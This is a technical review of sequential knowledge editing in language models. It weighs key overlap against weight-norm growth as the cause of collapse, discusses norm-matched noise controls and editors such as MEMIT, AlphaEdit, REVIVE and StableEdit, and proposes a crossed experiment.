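| 0.75 | 0.6050 | 10.77 |
| 1 | 0.5600 | 11.90 |
| 1.5 | 0.5250 | 15.68 |
| 2 | 0.3725 | 25.97 |

Even the weakest setting raised perplexity more than the norm-matched noise did, so every setting in the sweep probably changed the weights more than the noise did. At the strongest setting, selective-prediction error rose by 0.088, less than with MEMIT, although the MMLU score fell much further.

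This is good evidence that MEMIT's effect is more than general damage. A separate run with noise that lowered MMLU to 0.565 supports the same conclusion, since MEMIT's spread ratio was 0.366 lower than that run's (95% interval 0.276 to 0.452). The noise reproduced most of the shift in the median margin, 1.25 against MEMIT's 1.69, so only the loss of spread distinguishes the edits from noise.

The case is weaker for the gentle LoRA edits. Their MMLU score matched the unedited model's, but their perplexity of 28.96 was closer to that of the strongest noise. At similar perplexity, selective-prediction error rose by 0.107 with LoRA and 0.088 with noise, so general damage could account for most of the increase with LoRA.

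The sweep also shows that large enough random changes can wreck a model. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the aggressive LoRA edits grew so large that noise of the same norm destroyed the model too, so a matched control is informative only when the edited model still works.

### Removing one layer's changes

MEMIT changed five layers, and Anand tested their contributions by adding the saved weight changes back to the original model. Adding any one layer's change alone left the spread ratio between 0.97 and 1.03, compared with 0.62 for all five. Leaving out any one layer removed about half the effect, giving ratios from 0.79 to 0.85.

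The total norm can't explain this in a simple way. If the five changes had equal norms, removing one would reduce their combined norm by only 11%. The layers evidently reinforce each other, which makes sense because MEMIT spreads each edit across them. But either overlap or norm dominance could produce this reinforcement, since each layer's output affects the inputs of the layers above it.

### Shuffled targets

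At 100 edits, the aggressive LoRA edits and the same edits with shuffled targets reduced the spread of the margins almost equally, with ratios of 0.49 and 0.45. The pairing of subjects and answers therefore made little difference, and Anand attributes the effect to fine-tuning in general.

At 1,000 edits, the shuffled version broke the model and no longer worked as a control. With LoRA, MMLU fell to 0.3875 and perplexity rose to 238. With MEMIT, MMLU fell to 0.2825, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

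The MEMIT failure still helps identify the cause. Both runs edited the same subjects, so the subjects' keys in the unedited model, and the overlap of those keys with every bystander's, were also the same. Yet MMLU was 0.6050 with the intended targets and 0.2825 with shuffled ones. The difference must have come from the length of the residuals, their direction or both. Mismatched answers probably require longer residuals because they are often of the wrong kind, such as a city where the prompt asks for a language. A better control would shuffle targets only within a relation and rescale the residuals to their original lengths.

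### Collapse behind normal locality scores

Three of Anand's five combinations of model and editor fell to chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits. Mistral scored 0.2425 with MEMIT and 0.2125 with the aggressive LoRA settings, and Qwen scored 0.2750 with AlphaEdit. Edit success stayed at 1.00 and locality looked unremarkable. Anand used the editors' published settings but estimated C from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000, which may have made MEMIT and AlphaEdit less stable.

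AlphaEdit's results on Qwen depended heavily on the order and grouping of the edits.

| Edits per batch | Order | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | First | 0.2750 | 30.70 |
| 100 | Second | 0.2450 | 1,766.24 |
| 100 | Third | 0.5175 | 15.31 |
| 50 | First | 0.2275 | 63.06 |
| 200 | First | 0.5750 | 11.90 |

All five runs edited the same 1,000 facts, so differences in the original key overlap can't explain these results. Fewer, larger batches did less harm. The feedback loop between weights and values would predict this, because fewer searches for target values start from already enlarged weights. But solving for more facts together also lets the editor account for their overlap. Norm ratios would help to decide between these explanations, but Anand doesn't report them. Yang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit depends heavily on its size penalty, so another possible explanation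 is that the penalty was too weak for this model.

### Equal norms in ten spectral groups

A more controlled test changes only the part of the weight matrix that the noise affects. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* begins with the singular value decomposition of an MLP matrix in Llama-3-8B:

W = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each term takes the part of a key that lies along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and sends it out along uᵢ. The researchers divided the terms into ten groups, each with a tenth of the sum of the singular values. For one group at a time, they added noise that sent the group's input directions to random outputs, with the same Frobenius norm for every group.

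Noise in the first two groups, which contain the largest singular values, sharply reduced scores on general language tasks, while noise in the last three had little or no effect. Grouping the output directions instead gave a similar pattern. Because the Frobenius norm never changed, the direction of the noise must have caused the difference.

The dominant directions may not be more fragile in themselves. It takes fewer large singular values to make up a tenth of the total, so the first groups contain fewer directions and the noise in each direction is stronger. If noise of norm ε covers g input directions evenly, the output for a unit key lying within them changes by about ε/√g. That is 0.1ε for 100 directions and about 0.03ε for 1,000. Groups with equal numbers of directions would give a fairer comparison, especially if the tester also matched the average change in output on ordinary text.

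### Protecting the dominant directions

The REVIVE method deletes any part of an update that reads from a dominant input direction or writes to a dominant output direction. Over 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, this almost stopped the weights from growing.

| Edits | Norm of layer 3, MEMIT | Norm of layer 3, MEMIT with REVIVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.51 | 105.51 |
| 2,000 | 5,590.36 | 153.57 |
| 10,000 | 20,946.66 | 163.47 |

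After 10,000 edits, the norm ratio was about 199 without REVIVE's protection and 1.55 with it. Deleting part of an update always shortens it, but that effect alone seems too small to explain the difference. REVIVE may also interrupt the feedback loop by preventing edits from enlarging the outputs that were already largest.

Direction and norm changed together, so REVIVE's success doesn't show which mattered. The apparent rotation of the dominant directions during ordinary editing is similarly ambiguous. Once the added weights are many times larger than the original ones, they determine the matrix's largest singular values, so growth directly changes its dominant directions.

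Edits still damaged facts they didn't target when the weight norm grew only modestly. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J's locality was 66.5% with REVIVE's protection and 53.6% without it, compared with 83.5% before editing. In Llama-3-8B, expanding the protected share of the singular values from 5% to 30% raised locality from 59.7% to 71.9% but lowered efficacy from 94.5% to 88.9%. Weaker edits could explain some of the gain in locality.

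A norm-matched version would scale REVIVE's shortened updates back to their original norms. If the model still worked, the direction of the updates would explain the benefit better than their smaller norms.

### Weak directions in the hidden states

One theoretical study seems to reach the opposite conclusion about which directions are vulnerable. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, decompose the model's hidden states rather than its weights. If direction k has singular value σₖ across n inputs, its typical size is σₖ/√n. They divide the change cₖ that an edit makes along that direction by this size:

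Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

Equal absolute changes produce the largest relative changes in weak directions. A change of 1 is 1% of a direction's usual size if that size is 100, but ten times the usual size if that size is 0.1. This pattern follows from the definition of Rₖ, and Ren and colleagues stress that it concerns relative fragility rather than importance.

The two findings are compatible because one is about task scores after noise in the dominant directions of the weights, and the other is about relative changes in the weakest directions of the hidden states. A direction can change greatly compared with its normal size and still contribute almost nothing to the answer.

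Anand's matched noise barely affected the model, which suggests that large relative changes in weak directions are often harmless. Random noise spreads its output evenly over strong and weak directions on average, so it should cause such changes in the weak ones. One reason for the small effect is that layer normalization rescales the vector's overall length without bringing each direction to the same size.

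Ren and colleagues also correlated the median Rₖ with locality during sequential editing. The rank correlation was −0.91 for ROME and −0.73 for MEMIT, but 0.03 for AlphaEdit. The negative correlations don't establish a cause, because Rₖ increases with the size of the disturbance, and Rₖ and locality both change as edits accumulate.

### A measure that ignores row length

Hyperspherical energy offers a way to describe the weights without using their norm. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, scale every row wᵢ of the matrix to length 1, giving ŵᵢ, and then compute

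E = Σᵢ≠ⱼ ‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖⁻ˢ

for a positive constant s. The energy is low when the rows point in well-separated directions and high when they cluster. Multiplying the whole matrix by 5 has no effect on it.

Edits can nevertheless raise the energy and the norm together, because a large update with one dominant direction can turn many rows the same way. For example, when s = 2 and a matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), each ordered pair of rows contributes 0.5 to the energy. A rank-one update that adds (5, 5) to both rows gives (6, 5) and (5, 6), which are almost parallel, and the contribution rises to 30.5. Dividing out row length removes the effect of uniform growth on the energy, but the growth that edits produce can still change it.

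Liu, Gu and colleagues found that, across 5,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, falls in editing performance coincided with rapid changes in energy. They also present a theorem that the disturbance to existing knowledge is at least the squared change in energy divided by a constant.

The theorem doesn't separate direction from size. Its proof uses the original rows instead of the unit-length ones, so the energy in the theorem depends on row length. It also assumes that the inputs are orthonormal, which makes the total disturbance equal to ‖ΔW‖². Under that assumption, norm-matched noise would disturb the model exactly as much as the edits do, so this measure could not explain why the noise is less harmful.

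Their editor, SPHERE, weakens the parts of each update that respond to the main input directions of the weights. After 15,000 CounterFact edits with SPHERE, Llama-3-8B kept its general abilities at their original level. Efficacy, measured by whether the right answer was the model's top prediction, was 52.9%, against 4.4% for AlphaEdit. Accuracy on neighboring facts fell from 18.1% to 5.0% with SPHERE and to 0.6% with AlphaEdit, so preserving the arrangement of the rows evidently did not preserve most of these facts.

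### What matched noise fails to match

Two changes with the same Frobenius norm can have very different effects on a key. Suppose a noise matrix has d rows, dₘ columns and independent random entries with total norm F. Each entry has variance F²/(d·dₘ), so each of the d outputs for a unit key has that variance too. Their combined squared length averages F²/dₘ, and the key's value therefore moves by about

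F/√dₘ

A rank-one edit fully aligned with a unit-length key moves the value by F, the edit's Frobenius norm. At a width of 14,336, as in Llama-3-8B, that is about 120 times as far as a random change of the same norm would typically move it.

The gap between edits and matched noise is smaller after many edits. If 1,000 perpendicular edits each have norm 1, their total norm is about 32. Each edited key still moves by 1, but noise with a norm of 32 moves it by about 0.26. A bystander whose key points in a random direction moves by about 0.26 under either the edits or the noise. So if edits harm bystanders more than matched noise does, either the bystanders' keys overlap with the updates more than random keys would, or the residuals push the bystanders' values in more harmful directions.

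Random noise with the same norm as an edit can be harmless even if norm dominance is true. Suppose the edited layer's output for a unit key normally has length 1. A fully aligned update of norm 3 could increase it to 4, and if many keys shared that direction, the layer would produce much larger outputs on ordinary text. Noise of norm 3 would add only about 0.025, usually in an unrelated direction, so the length would barely change. Harmless noise therefore shows that a larger weight norm is not sufficient for damage, but it does not test the effect of larger outputs.

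Random noise can also disturb ordinary text more than the edit does, because editors that use C⁻¹ avoid the directions where ordinary keys are large. In the earlier example with C = diag(100, 1) and kₑ = (1, 1), noise of the same Frobenius norm would disturb ordinary text about seven times as much as the edit. A tester therefore has to measure the change in outputs and choose which quantity to match.

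| Level of matching | What the control and the edits share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | The total size of the weight change | The largest and the typical change in output |
| Spectral norm | The largest change for any unit key | The change for ordinary keys |
| Activation change | The average change in output on ordinary text | Which facts move, and in what direction |

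### Matching the spectral norm

The spectral norm of a weight change is its largest singular value, which is the most the change can move the output for any key of unit length. For a rank-one edit, it equals the Frobenius norm. For dense random noise in a 4,096-by-14,336 matrix, it is about 1/42 of the Frobenius norm. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) recommends comparing updates by spectral norm because updates and the weights they change can have very different distributions of singular values.

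The effect of noise also depends on which weights receive it. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) added noise to different selections of weights in Llama-2-7B. In its tests on random matrices, the choice of weights barely affected the Frobenius norm but could greatly affect the spectral norm.

A simple way to match both norms is to multiply the total change ΔW by a random orthogonal matrix Q on the key side, giving ΔWQ. This preserves the singular values and the rank but makes the change respond to different keys. If ΔWQ still did as much damage as the edits, the particular overlap between edited and bystander keys could not be the cause.

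*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* used a norm-matched random control in a fine-tuning experiment on OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model. It removed the largest singular component from the update to each of 112 matrices. This component contained about 15% of the squared norm of a typical update. Removing it kept accuracy on the old facts close to its original level, while removing a random rank-one matrix of equal norm did not help.

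Removing the real component reduced the update's norm by about 8%, while subtracting an unrelated one would increase it by about 7%. This difference is small and unlikely to explain the recovery. The experiment is strong evidence that a shared direction caused the forgetting, although it tested fine-tuning rather than closed-form edits.

*MixSD* (2026) found a similar pattern across about 40 fine-tuned checkpoints at each of three model sizes. Forgetting correlated more strongly with how closely the weight changes aligned with directions to which the original model was sensitive (0.56, 0.82 and 0.57) than with how far the weights moved (0.34, 0.02 and 0.10).

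### Matching the change in activations

A test of norm dominance needs a control that enlarges the layer's outputs as much as the edits do. The average disturbance on ordinary text is proportional to ‖ΔW C^(1/2)‖, so the tester can scale random noise until this quantity is the same for the noise as for the edits. In practice, it is safer to measure the outputs directly on held-out text, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues did with 1,000 unedited facts.

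Rotating the outputs gives an even closer match. Replacing ΔW with QΔW, where Q is now an orthogonal matrix on the value side, preserves the distance that every key's value moves:

‖QΔWk‖ = ‖ΔWk‖

The rotated update QΔW also preserves p for every bystander in a single-layer edit and changes only the direction of the movement. It should do nearly as much harm as ΔW if enlarged outputs caused the damage by outweighing the other layers, and less if the particular residual directions caused it. The total output, (W + QΔW)k, can still have a different length from (W + ΔW)k, so the tester should record the activation share in both models.

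A third version keeps the average disturbance on ordinary text but changes which facts receive it:

ΔW′ = ΔW C^(1/2) Q C^(−1/2)

If key overlap determines which facts are damaged, the damage should move to facts that overlap with the new update directions. If norm growth dominates, the damage should be widespread, provided that the outputs also grow as much as before. Redirecting the update will usually change the Frobenius norm. In the two-dimensional example, a 90-degree rotation reduces it from 0.99‖δ‖ to 0.14‖δ‖, even though the average disturbance stays the same. A single control therefore can't always match both the weight norm and the activation change.

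Studies that change activations directly have already used this level of matching. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether models could locate a concept vector inserted into their activations. With random vectors of the same length, their accuracy was at most 6.71%, far below their accuracy with concept vectors. The length of the inserted vector alone therefore did not account for the models' success with concept vectors.

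Random output directions can be too weak a control, however, because they may have little effect on later layers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) drew random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) used mixtures of real activations as a baseline. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) built its control from the model's own features, adding them in random order until their combined size matched the original intervention. An equivalent control for knowledge edits would replace each residual with one from an unrelated edit, scaled to the same length. This would keep the keys and the size of each change while still moving values in directions the model uses.

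## What damage looks like as edits accumulate

Overlap and weight growth should produce different curves for how far a bystander's value moves over a long sequence of edits. Readers can rarely tell from published scores which curve a model followed, because an answer changes only after its value has moved far enough, and either cause can lead to a sudden collapse.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, who discovered ROME's disabling edits in 2024, found that a model forgot in two phases. It gradually lost earlier edits and general abilities, then lost almost everything at once. A programming error in ROME explains much of the sudden phase, because the error produced disabling edits and one was enough to cause the collapse. But fixing the error did not stop the gradual damage, and models edited with methods that never had the error, such as MEMIT, also collapse suddenly after enough edits.

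### Three curves for one bystander

After n edits, a bystander's displacement is the length of the interference sum, dₙ = ‖Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ‖. Suppose the terms pᵢδᵢ are independent, with an average m (a vector) and a variance σ². The expected squared displacement is then

E[dₙ²] = nσ² + n²‖m‖²

If the overlaps average zero and are unrelated to the residuals, m is zero and the displacement grows as √n. If the terms share a direction, the second part eventually dominates and the displacement grows in proportion to n. The shift from √n to linear growth comes at about n = σ²/‖m‖², which is 100 edits when σ = 0.01 and ‖m‖ = 0.001.

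Both curves assume that residuals keep the same length. If each residual is longer than the last by a factor g, but the directions remain unrelated, the result is

E[dₙ²] = σ²(g²ⁿ − 1)/(g² − 1)

This growth is exponential. In the feedback loop between weights and values, g² equals R if residuals grow at the same rate as the weight norm. In the table's illustrative example, the first edit moves the bystander by 0.01 and g² is 1.01.

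| Edits | Unrelated terms (√n) | Aligned terms (n) | Growing residuals (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 10 | 14.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.45 | 20 | about 2,100 |

If the bystander's answer changes when the displacement reaches 1, it changes after 10,000 edits on the first curve, 100 on the second and about 464 on the third. The first and third curves are nearly the same for the first 100 edits, so an early measurement can't rule out later exponential growth.

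Real overlaps have heavy tails, which makes the curve for a single fact uneven. A thousand edits with overlaps of ±0.01 and unrelated residuals of length 1 together add 0.1 to the squared displacement, while one edit with an overlap of 0.5 adds 0.25. If overlap causes the damage, the displacement for some facts should jump when a particular edit arrives, even if the average across facts changes smoothly.

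### Whether interference grows linearly

Hu and colleagues expect damage to grow linearly with the number of edits, n, but their overlaps have zero mean, which suggests growth proportional to √n. If the overlaps are independent of the residuals, this holds even when all the residuals point the same way, because positive and negative overlaps push the bystander in opposite directions and partly cancel.

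Linear growth is still possible for individual facts. Hu and colleagues averaged over all pairs of facts, so their average could be zero even if half the bystanders had an average overlap of +0.001 with the edits and the other half had −0.001. Each bystander would then drift steadily if the residuals shared a direction. Steady drift could also occur if overlaps and residuals were related, for example if edits with positive overlap tended to push one way and edits with negative overlap the other.

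A tester can check this by averaging pᵢδᵢ over the edits separately for each bystander. An average of p across pairs is not enough.

### Limits on weight growth

How much the weights grow also depends on how the updates combine. Suppose an unedited matrix has norm 170 and receives 10,000 updates of norm 1, all perpendicular to each other and to the original weights. The squared norms then add, so the final norm is √(170² + 10,000), or about 197, and the norm ratio is 1.16. The slightly aligned updates in the earlier example would instead give a norm ratio of 6.

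In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues derive upper limits on the norm for three kinds of editor. Let r be the length of the longest residual, q the length of the longest key and c the smallest eigenvalue of C. They assume that the average squared component of the keys is at least α in every direction.

| Editor | Upper limit on the weight norm after t edits | Growth of the limit |
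|---|---|---|
| Ignores past edits | ‖W₀‖ + rt/(2√c) | Linear |
| Protects the keys of past edits | ‖W₀‖ + (rq/α)(1 + log t) | Logarithmic |
| Matches the batch solution | ‖W₀‖ + rq/α | Constant |

When an editor ignores past edits, each update has a norm of at most r/(2√c), and the total norm can grow in proportion to the number of edits, t. When an editor protects past keys, each edit enlarges the matrix it inverts, so the update at step t has a norm of at most rq/(αt). Adding these bounds over t edits gives (rq/α)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t), so the bound on the total norm grows roughly as log t.

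After every edit, the batch-equivalent editor has the same weights as if it had solved for all the edits so far at once. The norms of its residual and key matrices are at most r√t and q√t, and the inverse contributes 1/(αt), so the factors of t cancel and leave the constant rq/α.

Liu, Liu and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which these growth rates occur. Every edit has the same key and the same residual. If the key, the residual and C all equal 1, 10,000 edits add 5,000 to the weight with the first editor, about 8.8 with the second and almost exactly 1 with the third. This is the worst case for weight growth, and because the keys overlap completely and the residuals are perfectly aligned, it is also the worst case for interference.

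The logarithmic and constant limits apply only in the long run. Edited keys can't span the key space until there are at least as many keys as dimensions. Llama-3-8B has 14,336 key dimensions, more than the 10,000 edits in the experiments. Until the keys span the space, an edit whose key is perpendicular to all earlier ones still receives a full-sized update. The total change can therefore grow as √t even when the editor protects past keys.

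### Ten thousand edits, one at a time

Liu, Liu and colleagues built all three versions of MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit, and tested them on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They made 10,000 edits to each model, one per step. Versions that ignored past edits typically deteriorated within a few hundred edits, while versions that protected past keys lasted for thousands. The batch-equivalent versions performed best over the full sequence. The editors ranked in the same order on weight growth, and the weights grew least with the batch-equivalent versions.

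In the version of MEMIT that protects past keys, the weight norm jumped dramatically near 6,000 edits. Editing performance and accuracy on SST-2, a sentiment test, fell sharply at about the same time. Standard MEMIT, which ignores past edits, fails much earlier.

Batch-equivalent MEMIT had no such jump on Qwen3-8B. Locality here is the share of bystander prompts where the model's top prediction is the original answer. This is stricter than the usual CounterFact measure, which compares two answers.

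| Dataset and edits | Layer 4 norm | Layer 8 norm | Efficacy | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, 1,000 | 170 | 191 | 98.8% | 11.3% | 72.5% |
| CounterFact, 5,000 | 193 | 202 | 95.7% | 9.9% | 72.5% |
| CounterFact, 10,000 | 212 | 214 | 91.3% | 8.8% | 70.5% |
| zsRE, 1,000 | 168 | 191 | 94.8% | 38.2% | 73.5% |
| zsRE, 5,000 | 187 | 199 | 93.4% | 37.8% | 74.5% |
| zsRE, 10,000 | 208 | 209 | 90.9% | 37.2% | 70.5% |

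The upper limit for this editor is constant, but the norms still rose. On CounterFact, layer 4's norm rose by 7 between 1,000 and 2,000 edits, 11 between 2,000 and 4,000, and 18 between 4,000 and 8,000. This is faster than logarithmic growth, which would give equal gains for each doubling. It is slower than growth from equal perpendicular updates, which would raise the squared norm by the same amount with each edit. The squared norm rose by about 2,400 in the second thousand edits and only about 1,300 in the last thousand. An upper limit therefore doesn't predict the shape of the growth curve.

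Layer 4's norm rose by about a quarter on both datasets, while the locality score fell by 22% of its value on CounterFact and by 3% on zsRE. The layer's norm can't explain this difference. CounterFact's bystanders share a relation and an original answer with the edited fact, so edits may push their values in more harmful directions. But the datasets also test different kinds of question, which could account for some of the gap.

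The MMLU scores are too imprecise to add much. They are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions. If so, the drops from the first checkpoint to the last amount to only four and six questions.

Rounding can also cause some decline. Liu, Liu and colleagues ran the same batch-equivalent method in three ways that are identical in exact arithmetic. After 10,000 CounterFact edits, efficacy was 91.3% and locality 8.8% when they recalculated the weights from the original model each time, but 81.2% and 7.2% when they updated both the weights and the inverse matrix step by step. In theory, key overlap and norm growth are the same in all three versions, so a tester should check for numerical error before attributing a slow decline to either.

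### What the batch-equivalent editor changes

The batch-equivalent step adds this change for a new edit with key k:

(v − Wk)kᵀA⁻¹

Here W is the current matrix, A combines the sampled keys with all the edited keys, and v − Wk is the residual on the current weights. An editor that protects past keys and measures its residuals on the current weights would take the same step if it used the same target v. The important difference could therefore be that the batch-equivalent editor searches for v in the original model, while sequential editors normally search in the edited one.

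This would break the feedback loop, since enlarged weights could no longer lengthen the next target. The method's success is therefore some evidence that growing targets contribute to collapse.

Searching for targets in an already edited model doesn't always cause collapse, at least when the editor recalculates all the weights from the original ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues adapted their method to spread edits over several layers, as MEMIT does, then compared targets from the original model with targets from the current one. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, efficacy was 89.7% with the original model's targets and 93.8% with the current model's. Locality was 9.0% and 8.3%, respectively.

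### Why the bounds do not cover the final blow-up

The logarithmic limit holds only if r and q, the greatest lengths of residuals and keys, stay fixed. Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both can grow with the weights near collapse, so the limit does not rule out the sudden jump near 6,000 edits.

A small change to the assumption can make the norm grow much faster. Suppose each residual can be as long as a fixed multiple of the current weight norm. An editor that ignores past edits can then multiply the norm by a constant factor greater than 1 at each step, which allows exponential growth. An editor that protects past keys can multiply the norm by 1 + a/t at step t, where a is a constant. The product of these factors grows roughly as tᵃ, which can be far faster than log t.

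Weight norms also don't always rise smoothly. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that the norms oscillated strongly in the versions that ignored past edits, especially in GPT-J, where the norm could drop substantially from one edit to the next. The exponential formula describes an average trend, so it can't predict these swings.

The batch-equivalent editor in the main experiments is better protected against runaway growth because it takes its keys and residuals from the original model, where later weight changes can't lengthen them. But a new fact can still need an unusually long residual, so the limit on growth depends on the most demanding edit.

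### An editor that keeps working

Damage does not have to increase with every edit. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues introduce StableEdit, which uses the lifelong normalization described earlier. For each edit, it calculates the gradient g of the loss with respect to the edited matrix's output. It keeps a running mean μ and covariance Σ of these gradients over all edits so far, then computes

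g̃ = Σ^(−1/2)(g − μ)

Subtracting μ removes the component that the edits' gradients share, which could otherwise make interference grow linearly. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) whitens the gradients, so that they aren't consistently much larger in some directions than in others. It also keeps their scale stable if gradients grow during the sequence. A least-squares step with a size penalty then turns the normalized gradients into a weight update. StableEdit is based on UltraEdit, which rescales each entry separately instead of whitening.

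The researchers tested StableEdit on WikiBigEdit with about 17,000 and 500,000 edits.

| Model | Efficacy, 17,000 edits | Efficacy, 500,000 edits | Locality before editing | Locality, 17,000 edits | Locality, 500,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.9% | 74.5% | 41.6% | 47.4% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 81.2% | 72.4% | 38.9% | 45.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-J | 75.1% | 71.5% | 32.6% | 44.0% | 52.8% |
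| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.0% | 69.2% | 34.5% | 46.9% | 54.1% |

Locality rose in all four models, while efficacy fell in three. As on zsRE, a score based on reference answers can rise even when edits disturb facts they were not meant to change. The shorter and longer runs may also have tested different facts.

StableEdit handled 100 facts per step, so 500,000 edits required 5,000 changes to the weights. That is half as many changes as in the 10,000-edit experiments, although each change carried much more information. On another benchmark, StableEdit remained stable through 2 million edits, or 20,000 weight changes.

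Normalization does not guarantee stability. UltraEdit's performance on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped sharply between 400,000 and 500,000 edits, while StableEdit's stayed much steadier.

Earlier edits can even help later ones. Ma, Chen and colleagues measured success on the second half of a sequence of edits, both after running the whole sequence and after running only that half. Three editors with lifelong normalization did better on the later facts when they had also made the earlier edits.

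Better estimates of μ and Σ seem to account for much of this. StableEdit normally starts with some practice edits, a stage called warm-up. When the researchers used 100 examples to estimate the running statistics without changing any weights, the scores differed from those with full warm-up by an average of 0.52 points. StableEdit also remained effective after a sudden change of dataset. After 20,000 edits from one benchmark, efficacy on 400 edits from zsRE was 89.5%, compared with 93.3% without the switch.

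These results rule out edit count as a sufficient cause of damage, although they still can't separate overlap from norm growth.

### Why matching curves do not settle the cause

In the Qwen3-8B run on CounterFact, layer 4's norm rose and locality fell at every thousand-edit checkpoint, so their rank correlation is exactly −1. Edit count also has a rank correlation of −1 with locality, as would anything else that rose at every checkpoint, such as total overlap or the experiment's running time.

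Liu, Zhu and colleagues plot the norm ratio against editing success and report rank correlations, but their results have the same problem. Testing more editors doesn't remove it. Gupta, Fang and colleagues tracked eight general tasks over 2,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT, PMET (a variant of MEMIT) and MEND, and the weight norm rose in every case as the models deteriorated. But edits that could interfere with each other were also accumulating in every case, and the main singular directions of the weights, which REVIVE protects, can drift over the same period.

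Comparing changes between checkpoints is better than comparing levels because it removes the steady trend, but it can still fail near collapse, when everything changes quickly. A more useful comparison needs edit streams in which overlap and the norm ratio change differently over time.

### Readings that can separate the causes

Damage that appears while the norm ratio is still near 1 is evidence against norm growth as its cause. In the earlier example with a starting norm of 170, about 580 perpendicular updates of norm 1 would raise the norm ratio only to 1.01. The total change would have a norm of about 24, so a norm ratio near 1 rules out a larger matrix as the cause but not the size of the updates. A clear loss among high-p bystanders during those edits, with little loss among low-p bystanders, would point to overlap. The tester should also record the activation share, because the edited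 layer's output can grow before its weight norm changes much.

Comparing two streams with the same number of edits can separate the effect of overlap from the effect of edit count. The streams should have similar residual lengths, but one should have high overlap with the bystanders and the other low overlap. If the terms are unrelated, tripling the typical overlap triples the displacement, so the high-overlap stream needs only one-ninth as many edits to do the same damage. If norm growth causes the damage, both streams should follow the same curve when damage is plotted against the norm ratio. If overlap matters separately, the high-overlap stream should do more damage at the same ratio.

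Efficacy can depend heavily on the choice of edit stream. After 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit, Ma, Chen and colleagues measured an efficacy of 86.1% on zsRE but 6.4% on FEVER, a set of claims that the editor marks as true or false. FEVER's residuals may share directions more often because it has only two target answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, since efficacy was also 4.5% on UltraEditBench, which has varied answers. Without p and the norm ratio for each stream, the comparison doesn't identify a cause.

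Reversing the edit order tests whether earlier edits change later ones. If every residual were the same in both orders, a single-layer editor with a fixed C would finish with identical weights, because the order of addition doesn't matter. So a large difference in the final damage would mean earlier edits had altered later residuals. Longer residuals in the more damaged run would support the feedback loop, but if the residuals differed only in direction, interference would be the better explanation.

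The order of the edits also determines which edited facts have the most time to decay. An edit near the start of one run is near the end of the reversed run. If residuals are unrelated and keep their lengths, the squared displacements of that fact in the two runs should add up to the total interference from all the other edits. Overlap therefore predicts which early edits will survive, whereas if norm growth is the cause, failures should depend mainly on when the norm becomes too large.

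Anand's AlphaEdit runs came close to this test. They applied the same 1,000 facts in three orders, and the order clearly mattered. But AlphaEdit changes several layers and protects past keys, and either can make the result depend on order without a feedback loop.

When a model collapses, the tester should check whether the norm or the behavior changes first. Liu, Liu and colleagues report that the jump near 6,000 edits coincided with the fall in performance, but they don't report which came first. To find the order, a tester needs to save the model after every edit around the collapse and measure the norm ratio, residual length and bystander answers each time. Since norms can oscillate, only a rise that lasts for several edits should count as a jump.

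If behavior fails before the norm jumps, the jump can't have caused the initial failure. The damage may even have caused the jump, because the search for a target value may require a longer residual in a damaged model. If the norm jumps first, norm growth may be the cause, but accumulated interference could also have caused both changes, with different delays.

To find the cause, the tester could restart from a checkpoint shortly before the jump and continue with several different sets of facts. If the model collapses at about the same point each time, its accumulated weight changes are probably responsible. If it collapses with only one set, the tester should look in that set for an unusual edit, like one of ROME's disabling edits, and apply it to a fresh model.

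## Combining the tests in one experiment

Most of the tests so far change key overlap and norm growth together, so a good result doesn't show which change helped. A crossed design varies the two separately, comparing high and low overlap both when the norm is free to grow and when it is anchored. No published study appears to have run the full design, so this section proposes one, though researchers have already used most of its parts.

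### Two streams and two groups of bystanders

A combined experiment can use two streams of edits and two groups of bystander facts. Stream 1 overlaps heavily with group 1 but not with group 2, and stream 2 does the opposite. With only one group, a difference in damage between the streams could come from the weights growing at different rates rather than from overlap.

| Model | Change to the weights | High-overlap bystanders | Low-overlap bystanders |
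|---|---|---|---|
| 1, free | Stream 1 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| 1, anchored | Stream 1 with a norm anchor | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| 2, free | Stream 2 | Group 2 | Group 1 |
| 2, anchored | Stream 2 with a norm anchor | Group 2 | Group 1 |
| No edit | None | None | None |
| Noise | Random, one version per edited model | None | None |

Every edited model then has high-overlap and low-overlap bystanders at exactly the same weight norm. Each bystander is also high-overlap in some models and low-overlap in others, so a group of unusually fragile facts can't produce a false effect of overlap.

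The editor should change one layer, with a fixed C and no protection for past keys, as the corrected version of ROME does. Each bystander's p then stays the same throughout. Norm-Anchor Scaling can produce the anchored versions with little compute. Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured the anchor length from 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B in about eight minutes on one H100 GPU, and 100 facts gave almost the same length.

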